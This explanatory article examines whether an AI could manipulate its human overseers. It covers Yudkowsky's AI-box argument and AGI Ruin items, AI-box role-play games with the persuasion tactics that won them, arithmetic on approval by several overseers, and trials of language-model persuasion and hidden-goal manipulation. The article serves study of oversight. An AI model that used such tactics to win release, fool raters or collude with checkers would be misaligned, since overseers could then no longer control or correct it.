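# Humans are not secure systems: whether an AI could manipulate the people who supervise it

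## The argument that human supervisors can be manipulated

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person who judges an AI system's output or decides what the system may do. Examples include a rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers, a tester who looks for dangerous behaviour before release, and a manager who decides whether to switch a system on. Since 2002 the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that these people are a weak point in any plan for controlling a very capable AI, because the AI could persuade or manipulate them into letting it do what it wants.

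Nearly every AI safety scheme includes a human overseer. Developers commonly train a chatbot to behave well by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model towards the highly rated ones. Before release, someone reads the test results and decides whether to proceed. Even when one AI checks another, a person still has to decide that the checker is trustworthy. The clearest example is the AI box, which isolates an AI from the world except for a narrow channel, usually text, to its overseers. Even a secure box is useless unless someone reads the AI's output. In the role-played version that Yudkowsky devised, only one person, the gatekeeper, can let the AI out.

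An AI can also change an overseer's mind honestly. If it points out a real bug in the test that made it look dangerous, the overseer ought to be swayed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats persuasion as the kind of influence that works through a person's thinking, unlike coercion, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Manipulation misleads people or exploits their weaknesses without giving them good reasons. Overseers can also make mistakes without being influenced, as when a tired reviewer misses a flaw that nobody hid. Honest persuasion, manipulation and error are hard to tell apart from outside because the overseer takes the same action in each case. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody built them to.

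### From the 2002 dialogue to "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky opened a 2002 web page on AI boxes with a dialogue between two unnamed speakers. The first proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until it has convinced them that it is safe. The second grants that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but says a "transhuman" AI would convince the programmers to release it, however good the hardware, because "humans are not secure." Later writers use the term superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. The first speaker objects that a person can always say no. The second replies that the AI would make that person want to say yes. When the first still cannot imagine any words that would do this, the second proposes a bet over a private text chat, with a human playing the AI. Yudkowsky played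 that part and won the first two games.

In computing, a program is secure if no input can make it do something its owner has forbidden. Programmers can sometimes prove that a small program is secure, but nobody can prove it of a person. The first speaker's confidence rests on being unable to think of an input that would work. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says that when someone can't think of a convincing argument, their brain is searching for one and hasn't found it yet, so one may still exist.

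The 2002 page offers little reason to think that it does. Yudkowsky gave one in item 36 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a list of 43 points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the full design of an air conditioner could study every pipe and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws that they don't know about. Yudkowsky thinks we are similarly ignorant of how human minds work. We know that optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and mania occur, but we have no theory to predict what else a brain might do under the right stimulus.

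He contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, which is so simple that a person can learn every line of play, and then even a superintelligence can do no better than draw. In a complicated domain that we understand poorly, he expects us to lose to "magic", meaning that even someone who saw the AI's strategy would not understand why it worked. Like the dialogue, the item includes a limit. He concedes that a box may work for weak systems, writing that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs", where an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.

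Items 18 and 20 of the list apply the same worry to training, where the overseer is a rater. Item 18 concerns the reward signal, the score that determines which outputs training reinforces. When humans supply the score, the same high score can result from a good output, from an output that fooled the rater or, in the extreme case, from the AI replacing the rater with something that gives high scores.

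According to item 20, raters' mistakes also follow patterns. Random mistakes would average out over many thousands of ratings. But suppose raters prefer confident answers with footnotes to hesitant ones without, whichever is right. A model that learns to predict the ratings will learn this preference, and a model that maximises the ratings will produce confident answers with footnotes when raters cannot check them. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens with real raters.

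Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator, they expect that a new superintelligence would at first need humans to let it work, and so might need to manipulate them.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The safety scheme depends at some point on a human decision.
2. The AI can affect the person who makes that decision.
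3. Human minds have exploitable faults, which we understand poorly.
4. A capable enough AI will find faults that let it change the decision.
5. The AI has a motive to use them.

If all of these hold, the human decision gives no reliable protection against that AI.

Anyone who knows a scheme's design can check whether it depends on a person and whether the AI can reach that person. Sources disagree somewhat about how much reach the AI would need to manipulate them. *AGI Ruin* suggests that an AI much smarter than humans would probably need only to produce outputs that they look at. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), a survey of eight safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory, one respondent was more guarded and thought a text-only channel would probably be enough if the AI was advising many people who tended to defer to it and its developers weren't being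 careful.

The claim that minds have faults is also empirical, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But the faults Yudkowsky lists don't establish the faults the argument depends on. An afterimage is a quirk of the visual system, and it doesn't imply a comparable quirk in how a person decides whether to sign a release form.

Premise 4, that a capable enough AI will find such faults, is an extrapolation, and the argument depends mostly on it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, see no fundamental blocker that would hold AI at human-level capabilities, but their judgement is about AI in general, not persuasion in particular. A commenter on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has shaped people to persuade one another but not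 to prove theorems. That guess now looks wrong, at least for text, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in controlled trials. Still, shifting a stranger's view of a policy is much easier than manipulating an overseer who expects the attempt.

The AI's motive to manipulate is also partly an extrapolation. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than us would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic, because power would help them achieve those objectives. In Yudkowsky's standard example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips has reason to persuade its programmers that it is friendly. Both arguments apply only if the AI has bad objectives and plans how to achieve them. Current systems provide a little evidence on this.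 The pseudonymous writer "lc" observed in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* that today's AI agents accept amended instructions mid-task without resisting, though a commenter replied that this may change as systems become more coherent. The training version of the argument doesn't require a motive, because if raters reward misleading answers, training will select for them whether or not the model has any plans.

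### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly not disputed item 36. *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (Noosphere89, 2024) answers nearly twenty of the 43 items but skips that one. Noosphere89 does dispute item 18, arguing that developers can use synthetic data to teach a model human values early in training, before it is able to deceive anyone. The eight DeepMind researchers put items 18 and 36 among those they agreed with most. This is weaker support than it seems, because respondents often accepted an argument as stated while disagreeing about how much risk followed from it. lc, who is harsh about much of the list, seems to accept items 18, 20 and 36 without comment. The objections worth answering come from writing about the list as a whole or about persuasion in general.

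lc's main complaint is that vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" do most of the arguing, and that Yudkowsky makes no predictions that anyone could test. A DeepMind respondent likewise remarked that "sufficiently high" was doing a lot of the work in item 2, on how easily a powerful AI could take over. The charge even supplies the title of an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among critiques of the 2025 book. It fits item 36 well. If an overseer resists an AI, then the AI was too weak. If nobody can describe how the manipulation would work, that is what the item predicts.

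Arguably, whoever proposes to rely on the overseer bears the burden of proof, since engineers don't certify a lock just because they can't imagine how to pick it. This is fair, but on its own it would rule out every safeguard anyone has proposed. The argument is better if it doesn't depend on seemingly magical powers of persuasion. In *Near mode thinking on AI* (2024), Olli Järviniemi predicts that the earliest superhuman persuaders will work by ordinary means, and contrasts this with the picture in items 18 and 20. On this view, they will choose their words a bit more carefully and make slightly better use of what they know about the listener, much as a chess program wins by looking a little further ahead. Researchers can test an argument built on that kind of persuasion by measuring how persuasive AI systems are compared with people, and on which decisions.

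Others doubt that people's exploitable faults are enough to let an AI control them. Optical illusions, for example, fool nearly everyone about the lengths of lines but don't give anyone control over people's decisions. A later reviewer of Järviniemi's post argues that the evidence shows AI persuading people briefly on topics that aren't salient to them, and that people are very hard to persuade on topics that are. The reviewer cites *Not Born Yesterday*, Hugo Mercier's book on whom people trust, but also expects AI persuasion to improve in jumps, so the reassurance is temporary. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relays a social form of the objection from a friend of its author, who argues that a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas people notice strange events, adapt and push back.

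The essay answers that an AI could succeed with much less than total control. Dictators have taken over countries with merely human powers of persuasion. It concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that an AI could back many human proxies at once and drop those who made no progress. The AI could also concentrate on the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect good outcomes from AI.

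A plainer answer is that overseers must sometimes say yes to do their job. The gatekeeper in the 2002 dialogue can refuse forever without losing anything, but a working overseer who refuses everything has a very expensive machine that does nothing. The AI therefore needs only to make a bad proposal look like the good ones. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the related point that overseers will have strong incentives to believe the AI, unlike the reluctant customer people imagine a salesman working on, and that the main question is whether they notice anything is off.

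Manipulation matters less if overseers can check the AI's work directly, because they then have less need to trust the AI. Yudkowsky claims in item 30 that humans could not check any output powerful enough to save the world. Noosphere89 and one of the DeepMind respondents disagree, arguing that verifying a solution is generally easier than producing it.

### Requiring several people to agree

The obvious remedy is to require a second person's approval. Yudkowsky excluded committees from the standard 2002 game but suggested them as variants. In one, the AI may talk secretly with any member, who may then tell the others about the conversation, truthfully or falsely.

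Requiring a second approver can make manipulation much less likely to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each attempt to manipulate an overseer has a 1% chance of success, and the AI makes 300 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Now suppose an attempt succeeds only if it manipulates two approvers, who react independently. Each attempt then has a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of success, or one in ten thousand, and the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts drops to about 3%. The AI would need about 30,000 attempts to get back to 95%.

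All of that gain comes from multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if one approver is no more likely to yield when the other does. When the same AI advises both, one is much more likely to yield if the other does. They read the same report with the same result missing, they share ordinary human faults, and the AI can tell each of them that the other is already satisfied. The gain therefore depends on how often the second approver yields to an attempt that has already won over the first.

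| Chance that the second approver yields, given that the first has | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 78% |
| 100% (the second adds nothing) | 1% | 95% |

If the approval rule keeps each yes valid for later attempts, the AI can win over the two approvers on different attempts. Even if the approvers are fully independent, both will then have yielded within 300 attempts with 90% probability.

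In other ways, the example overstates the AI's chances. The 1% might be the share of overseers who can be manipulated at all, rather than the chance that any given attempt succeeds. In that case, the 300th attempt on the same person would be no more likely to work than the first. Overseers who catch an attempt can also prevent further ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the AI shut down, the AI's overall chance of success is about one in six, even if it would keep trying indefinitely.

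A second approver is most useful when they have information the AI does not control, such as test results from a separate team or advice from a different AI. Commenting on item 20, one DeepMind respondent described a major hope of this kind, which is to make the oversight process as a whole smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the errors that remain. Yudkowsky had already answered this hope in item 35, where he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to strike bargains with each other, so that a checker might pass a dangerous design in return for a share of the proceeds. That item was among the most controversial in the DeepMind survey. One respondent found it hard to imagine very intelligent agents playing any game that humans intend for them. Another disagreed with the item if Yudkowsky meant it to cover debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in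 front of a judge, usually a person.

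## The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky's 2002 bet let people try out the argument. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they chat privately by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out. Otherwise, the gatekeeper wins and, in the original version, collects a small payment from the AI player.

### The rules

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the others down after the second game. These matter most:

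- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not use real-world bribes or threats. The AI can promise the gatekeeper the moon, but the person playing it can't promise $100 after the game.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing "you are out" doesn't count. Persuading them to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine doesn't count either, even if a real AI could escape that way.
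- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The AI player dictates the result of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one by saying so. The gatekeeper doesn't have to care.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole authority over the release and may not consult real friends during the game.
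- Neither player reveals anything but the outcome, unless both consent.

The game isn't balanced, and Yudkowsky didn't intend it to be. In a mailing-list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he contrasts it with role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance. He writes that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

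### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell released Yudkowsky in March 2002, giving up $10, and David McFadzean released him that July, giving up $20. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, McFadzean knew about the first release and had said it didn't prove anything.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out of the box. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose", and says the effort wrecked him for that day and the next. His only comment on his methods is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way."

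Three wins in five is a success rate of 60%, but five games are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Suppose every game has the same chance *p* of a release, independently of the others. The chance of three or more releases in five is then 10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵, which is 2.5% when *p* is about 15%. The chance of three or fewer is 2.5% when *p* is about 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

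Even this interval assumes a random sample, which Yudkowsky didn't have. In 2002 he said he would play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine a transhuman AI persuading them. The three later opponents seemed to him merely curious. He also played the AI every time and chose when to stop. We therefore can't use the interval to estimate how often the staff of an AI company would give in.

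Yudkowsky told the same mailing list in July 2002 that the experiment had a narrower purpose, which was to refute people who couldn't imagine an AI convincing them. One sincere release is enough for that. If Russell was sincerely persuaded, a superintelligence could presumably have persuaded him too. The two refusals are weaker evidence that an AI would fail, since they show only that one human failed to persuade two others.

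### Games by other players

Others took up the game, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The most persistent was a pseudonymous member called Tuxedage, who lost his first game as the AI in 2013 after five hours and about 14,000 words. The gatekeeper, MixedNuts, had given him a 3% chance of winning, but said afterwards that Tuxedage would probably have won if they hadn't been playing over text chat. Tuxedage had researched MixedNuts's personality beforehand and concluded that emotional appeals work better than logic, and that threats almost never work.

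In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, the latter against SoundLogic. When readers asked whether letting the AI out had been the right decision, SoundLogic thought about it and said no. SoundLogic described something like an induced phase of wanting to release the AI, which took quite a while to pass. A real overseer who changed their mind after releasing an AI might be too late to contain it.

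Tuxedage then lost to two gatekeepers who had each paid $300 to play and would have owed another $450 if they had let the AI out. One of them, Alexei, worried that controlling the story let the AI player win too easily, so they agreed that Alexei would control it instead. For example, if the AI argued that 150,000 people died every day it stayed boxed, he could reply that in this world nobody dies. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, but Tuxedage reports that Alexei now thinks he would have lost under the original rules. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts and used them to disrupt his script. Tuxedage later beat a different anonymous player.

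One AI win has a published log, though part of it was reconstructed from memory. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes a game against Tarwedge, a regular online role-playing partner who put the AI's chance of winning at 0%. For about two hours, Tarwedge controlled the pace by giving the AI questions and chores. The AI then pleaded that isolation was cruel and would wear its mind down. It realised mid-conversation that the staff could solve this by restoring it from a backup, and it begged for reassurance that they hadn't already done so. Tarwedge ran out of answers and let it out. The agreed time had ended about two minutes earlier, but Tarwedge hadn't thought to check the clock.

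pinkgothic had privately decided that this AI was friendly. Tarwedge had no way to know that, and an unfriendly AI could have made the same plea. A third party who reviewed the logs accepted the win. She did think that the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers had built the AI and deferred to the gatekeeper, might have helped it a little.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), the gatekeeper, Datawitch, describes releasing a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. Datawitch had at first dismissed the proposal to play because losing to another human seemed impossible.

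| AI player | Gatekeeper | What a release cost the gatekeeper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Two others | Thousands of dollars | Refused (both) |
| Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not stated | Refused |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | Refused |
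| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $450 | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $450 | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Another anonymous player | Not stated | Released |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Not stated | Released |
| Ra | Datawitch | Nothing | Released |
| A first-time AI player | Anonymous | Not stated | Refused |

Gatekeepers let the AI out in seven of these fourteen games, but the share across all games played is probably lower, because some gatekeeper wins go unreported. A commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same, since that result surprises nobody. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that there had been many games and that the AI winning was "definitely the exception rather than the norm."

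### The dispute over secrecy

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of his conversations secret because, he wrote, readers who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper will find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password."

The reaction to pinkgothic's log suggests that Yudkowsky had judged readers correctly. One of the first commenters wrote that they would never do what Tarwedge did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI, but still found the log convincing evidence that somebody would. Another argued that publishing it had done more to make an escape seem plausible than Yudkowsky's silence had.

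Secrecy also means that outsiders must take the players' word for what happened. A scientist in *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread begun by Byzantine Laser, asked why anyone should believe that the games took place, since one person could have used both accounts. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) raises the concern that the AI player might have threatened the gatekeeper's family in real life. The rules forbid this, but outsiders cannot check whether the players followed them.

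Publishing a log wouldn't remove all doubt, because players could fake one. Having someone trustworthy read it is more practical. Third parties read the logs of Tuxedage's win against SoundLogic and his loss to the anonymous gatekeeper, and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes invention or bribery much less likely in those games. Yudkowsky's wins haven't been checked this way, though a poster in Byzantine Laser's thread who knew some of the people involved thought they were very sincere.

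Privacy may also help the AI player win. A commenter on *AI box*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that gatekeepers will answer differently if they expect the public to read their replies. Datawitch agrees that the conversation with Ra would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A laboratory would offer less privacy, because colleagues could read the logs and an overseer would have to explain the decision to them.

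The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested a way to put the gatekeeper's reputation at stake without publishing the game. Third parties would question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

### What the gatekeeper stands to lose

Critics have said since the first games that gatekeepers may give in because nobody is really harmed and they have little to lose. The results in the table give this some support. In the nine games with a known cost, gatekeepers yielded in all four where yielding cost $40 or less, and in one of the five where it cost $450 or more. If the cost made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That figure deserves little weight, because the expensive games attracted different people and many cheap ones probably went unreported. In Yudkowsky's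 games alone, both cheap games would be among his three wins 30% of the time by chance.

The one win with a lot of money at stake isn't a clear exception either. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, later said he had entered the experiment intending to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a real motive outside the game to win. Two commenters on Datawitch's post offered ten-to-one bets, staking at least $10,000 of their own money, that no human could make them yield.

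But money can distort the game in the other direction. A gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake has a reason to refuse even if the AI has convinced them that releasing it would be best for the imaginary world. Real overseers would have strong reasons to refuse a dangerous AI, but also something to gain by releasing a useful one.

Some gatekeepers may yield to make a point about AI risk, though this suspicion is harder to test. Many players already worried about the subject. One commenter on Tuxedage's first report even scripted an appeal for the AI player, who would say that keeping it in would lead people to conclude that boxing works, so the gatekeeper should do the right thing and let it out. That arguably breaks the rule against real-world inducements, but in a secret game nobody outside would know. A real AI could not use this appeal. The suspicion fits Datawitch, who already believed that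 a superintelligence could escape, better than Tarwedge, who said beforehand that he wanted to test his own resolve and who yields to a plea about cruelty in the published log.

### How the game differs from real oversight

A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* said that they would usually respond to a real boxed AI by thinking about it overnight and asking some other smart people. The game doesn't allow this, because if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and carry on. A real overseer could also end the conversation, and Tarwedge would have won the game by checking the time.

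In Byzantine Laser's thread, a poster called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's comparison with prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way because prisons have a system of checks, whereas in the game one person can let the AI out. Another poster noted that psychologists talk to prisoners without holding the keys to their cells. An AI company could likewise separate the job of talking to the AI from the power to release it, although whoever held that power would still need to hear about the AI from somebody.

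Other differences make the game harder for the AI. Datawitch notes that the gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, rather than every working day, and that the AI player can't escape without permission. The frustrated AI player's game shows how much the second restriction matters. The gatekeeper stalled by citing regulations and checking with colleagues, and officially won after 2 hours and 20 minutes. By then the AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and its nanobots had been released into the atmosphere.

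Defenders of the experiments argue mainly that the AI player is only human, so if Ra can persuade Datawitch in an evening, a superintelligence with far more skill and time should find it easier. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the human wins didn't depend on conditions a real AI would lack, such as a gatekeeper who knows that nothing will happen if they let the AI out. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Shulman, who let him out, still favours some form of boxing because it is cheap and potentially helpful, especially for systems that are only modestly superhuman.

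### One sentence

Yudkowsky later proposed a much harder version in the comments on Tuxedage's first report. The gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can send one sentence before that happens. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but thought he had a decent chance of winning if the stakes were high enough and the gatekeeper believed they could keep a superhuman AI boxed.

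The sentence only has to make the gatekeeper read another, not win the AI's freedom. One suggestion was to ask whether the gatekeeper would like to find out how the AI might try to persuade them. When LessWrong members tried out opening lines on each other in *AI box*, they destroyed many of the imaginary AIs immediately, but some admitted that they wanted to hear more. One line offered useful advice without asking for release. One member could find no good reason to destroy that AI yet, but another destroyed it because advice from a hostile superintelligence is dangerous.

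Alicorn, another LessWrong member, thought the chat system's message limit of about four tweets might leave too little room for a superintelligence's extra intelligence to help much. She argued that there must be some length below which it wouldn't help enough, since even the best possible one-character message won't convince anyone of much. She expected that if she lost, it would be because she was curious about what would happen next, and she thought she would indulge that curiosity more readily in a game she could accept losing than with a real AI.

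## How persuasive language models are in controlled trials

In the box games, a human played the AI. Researchers have since run trials in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, try to change the minds of thousands of people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with the most persuasive humans they could recruit. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. It preregistered all four, putting its methods and planned analyses on record before collecting data.

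In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The main result is the change in average agreement compared with the control group, measured in percentage points.

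The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions. To find talented amateurs, the team put 1,154 people through a four-round persuasion tournament and invited roughly the top tenth. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the topics that everyone argued about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

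| Human persuaders | Their shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. When the team estimated a separate effect for each human, the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was four points below the AI's. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

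In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

### Why the AI won

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about a minute and a half over each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached ones, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. This fits Alicorn's guess about message limits in the one-sentence box game, but the restricted AI still shifted people by nearly ten points.

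Longer replies have room for more checkable claims. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 such claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted one. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much it taught them, and about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

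Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

It is less clear why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The number of claims can't explain everything. Coached debaters tied with a restricted AI that made 12 claims per conversation, although the coaching figures imply that the debaters made only four or five. The team had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so a model with other instructions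 might succeed or fail for other reasons.

These results are close to Järviniemi's prediction that the first superhuman persuaders would use ordinary means, although the AI gained its lead by saying more rather than by choosing its words better. They don't require an undiscovered fault in the human mind. This is awkward for overseers, whose job includes reading long, factual reports. They can check the claims, but checking 37 claims takes them much longer than it takes an AI to produce them.

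### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

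A brief effect is enough if the person acts before it fades and cannot undo the action. The donors decided straight after the chat, and their money was gone by the time the effect wore off. An overseer who approves a release at the end of a meeting is in a similar position, as was SoundLogic in the box game.

A mandatory delay might therefore help, but the trial doesn't show how long it should be. The team measured attitudes immediately and then not again for months, so most of the effect could have faded within a day or lasted for months. An AI that works with the same overseer every day also has many chances to renew the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it.

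### Arguing for wrong answers

Quiz questions have correct answers, so they can show whether an AI led people towards the truth or away from it. Policy questions often can't, because they have no agreed answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions each and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, or a human who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

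Participants chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. These last two figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so accuracy is a fairer measure. It was 70.2% for people working alone, 62.4% with a misleading human and 55.1% with a misleading Claude, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much. When arguing for the right answer, Claude raised accuracy to 82.4%, compared with 78.0% for the humans. An overseer who ignored everything such a system wrote would lose that benefit.

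A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a weaker result. The model was not clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment when it argued for right answers, but it was when it argued for wrong ones (34.7% against 28.2%).

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly one point per question. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who resisted a misleading human in the same way followed that human just as often afterward.

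This suggests that people who catch an AI in an error will trust it less afterwards, which is encouraging for overseers. But they have to know some of the answers already, and the AI has to be wrong often enough for them to notice. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. An AI that cared about only one decision could instead be honest about everything else and have a good record by the time that decision came.

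Liu and colleagues found a different explanation for the AI's lead. Claude wrote about five times as much as the humans, but when the team considered length and style together, only its use of words such as "completely" reliably explained part of its advantage. The AI in the policy experiments used fewer such words than its human rivals and still won, so confident wording can't be the general explanation, and the volume of claims may not be either.

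### Instructions to manipulate

Neither of these trials separated manipulation from other kinds of persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran what amounts to a hidden-goal trial, in which an AI adviser has instructions to steer a person towards a choice without revealing that aim. Each of the 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

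The adviser was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. In another, it had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The remaining participants didn't talk to an AI and read cards with a one-sided selection of arguments. The table shows how many of the people who started out leaning the other way switched sides.

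| Topic | AI with instructions to manipulate | AI with only the hidden goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Effects on what people did with their money were smaller. After talking to the manipulative version about investments, 62% staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The differences for policy donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

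In the policy conversations, a second AI found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging a group or casting doubt on people's sources of information was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting. The second AI was also unreliable on borderline cases, where it matched human judgements 57% of the time.

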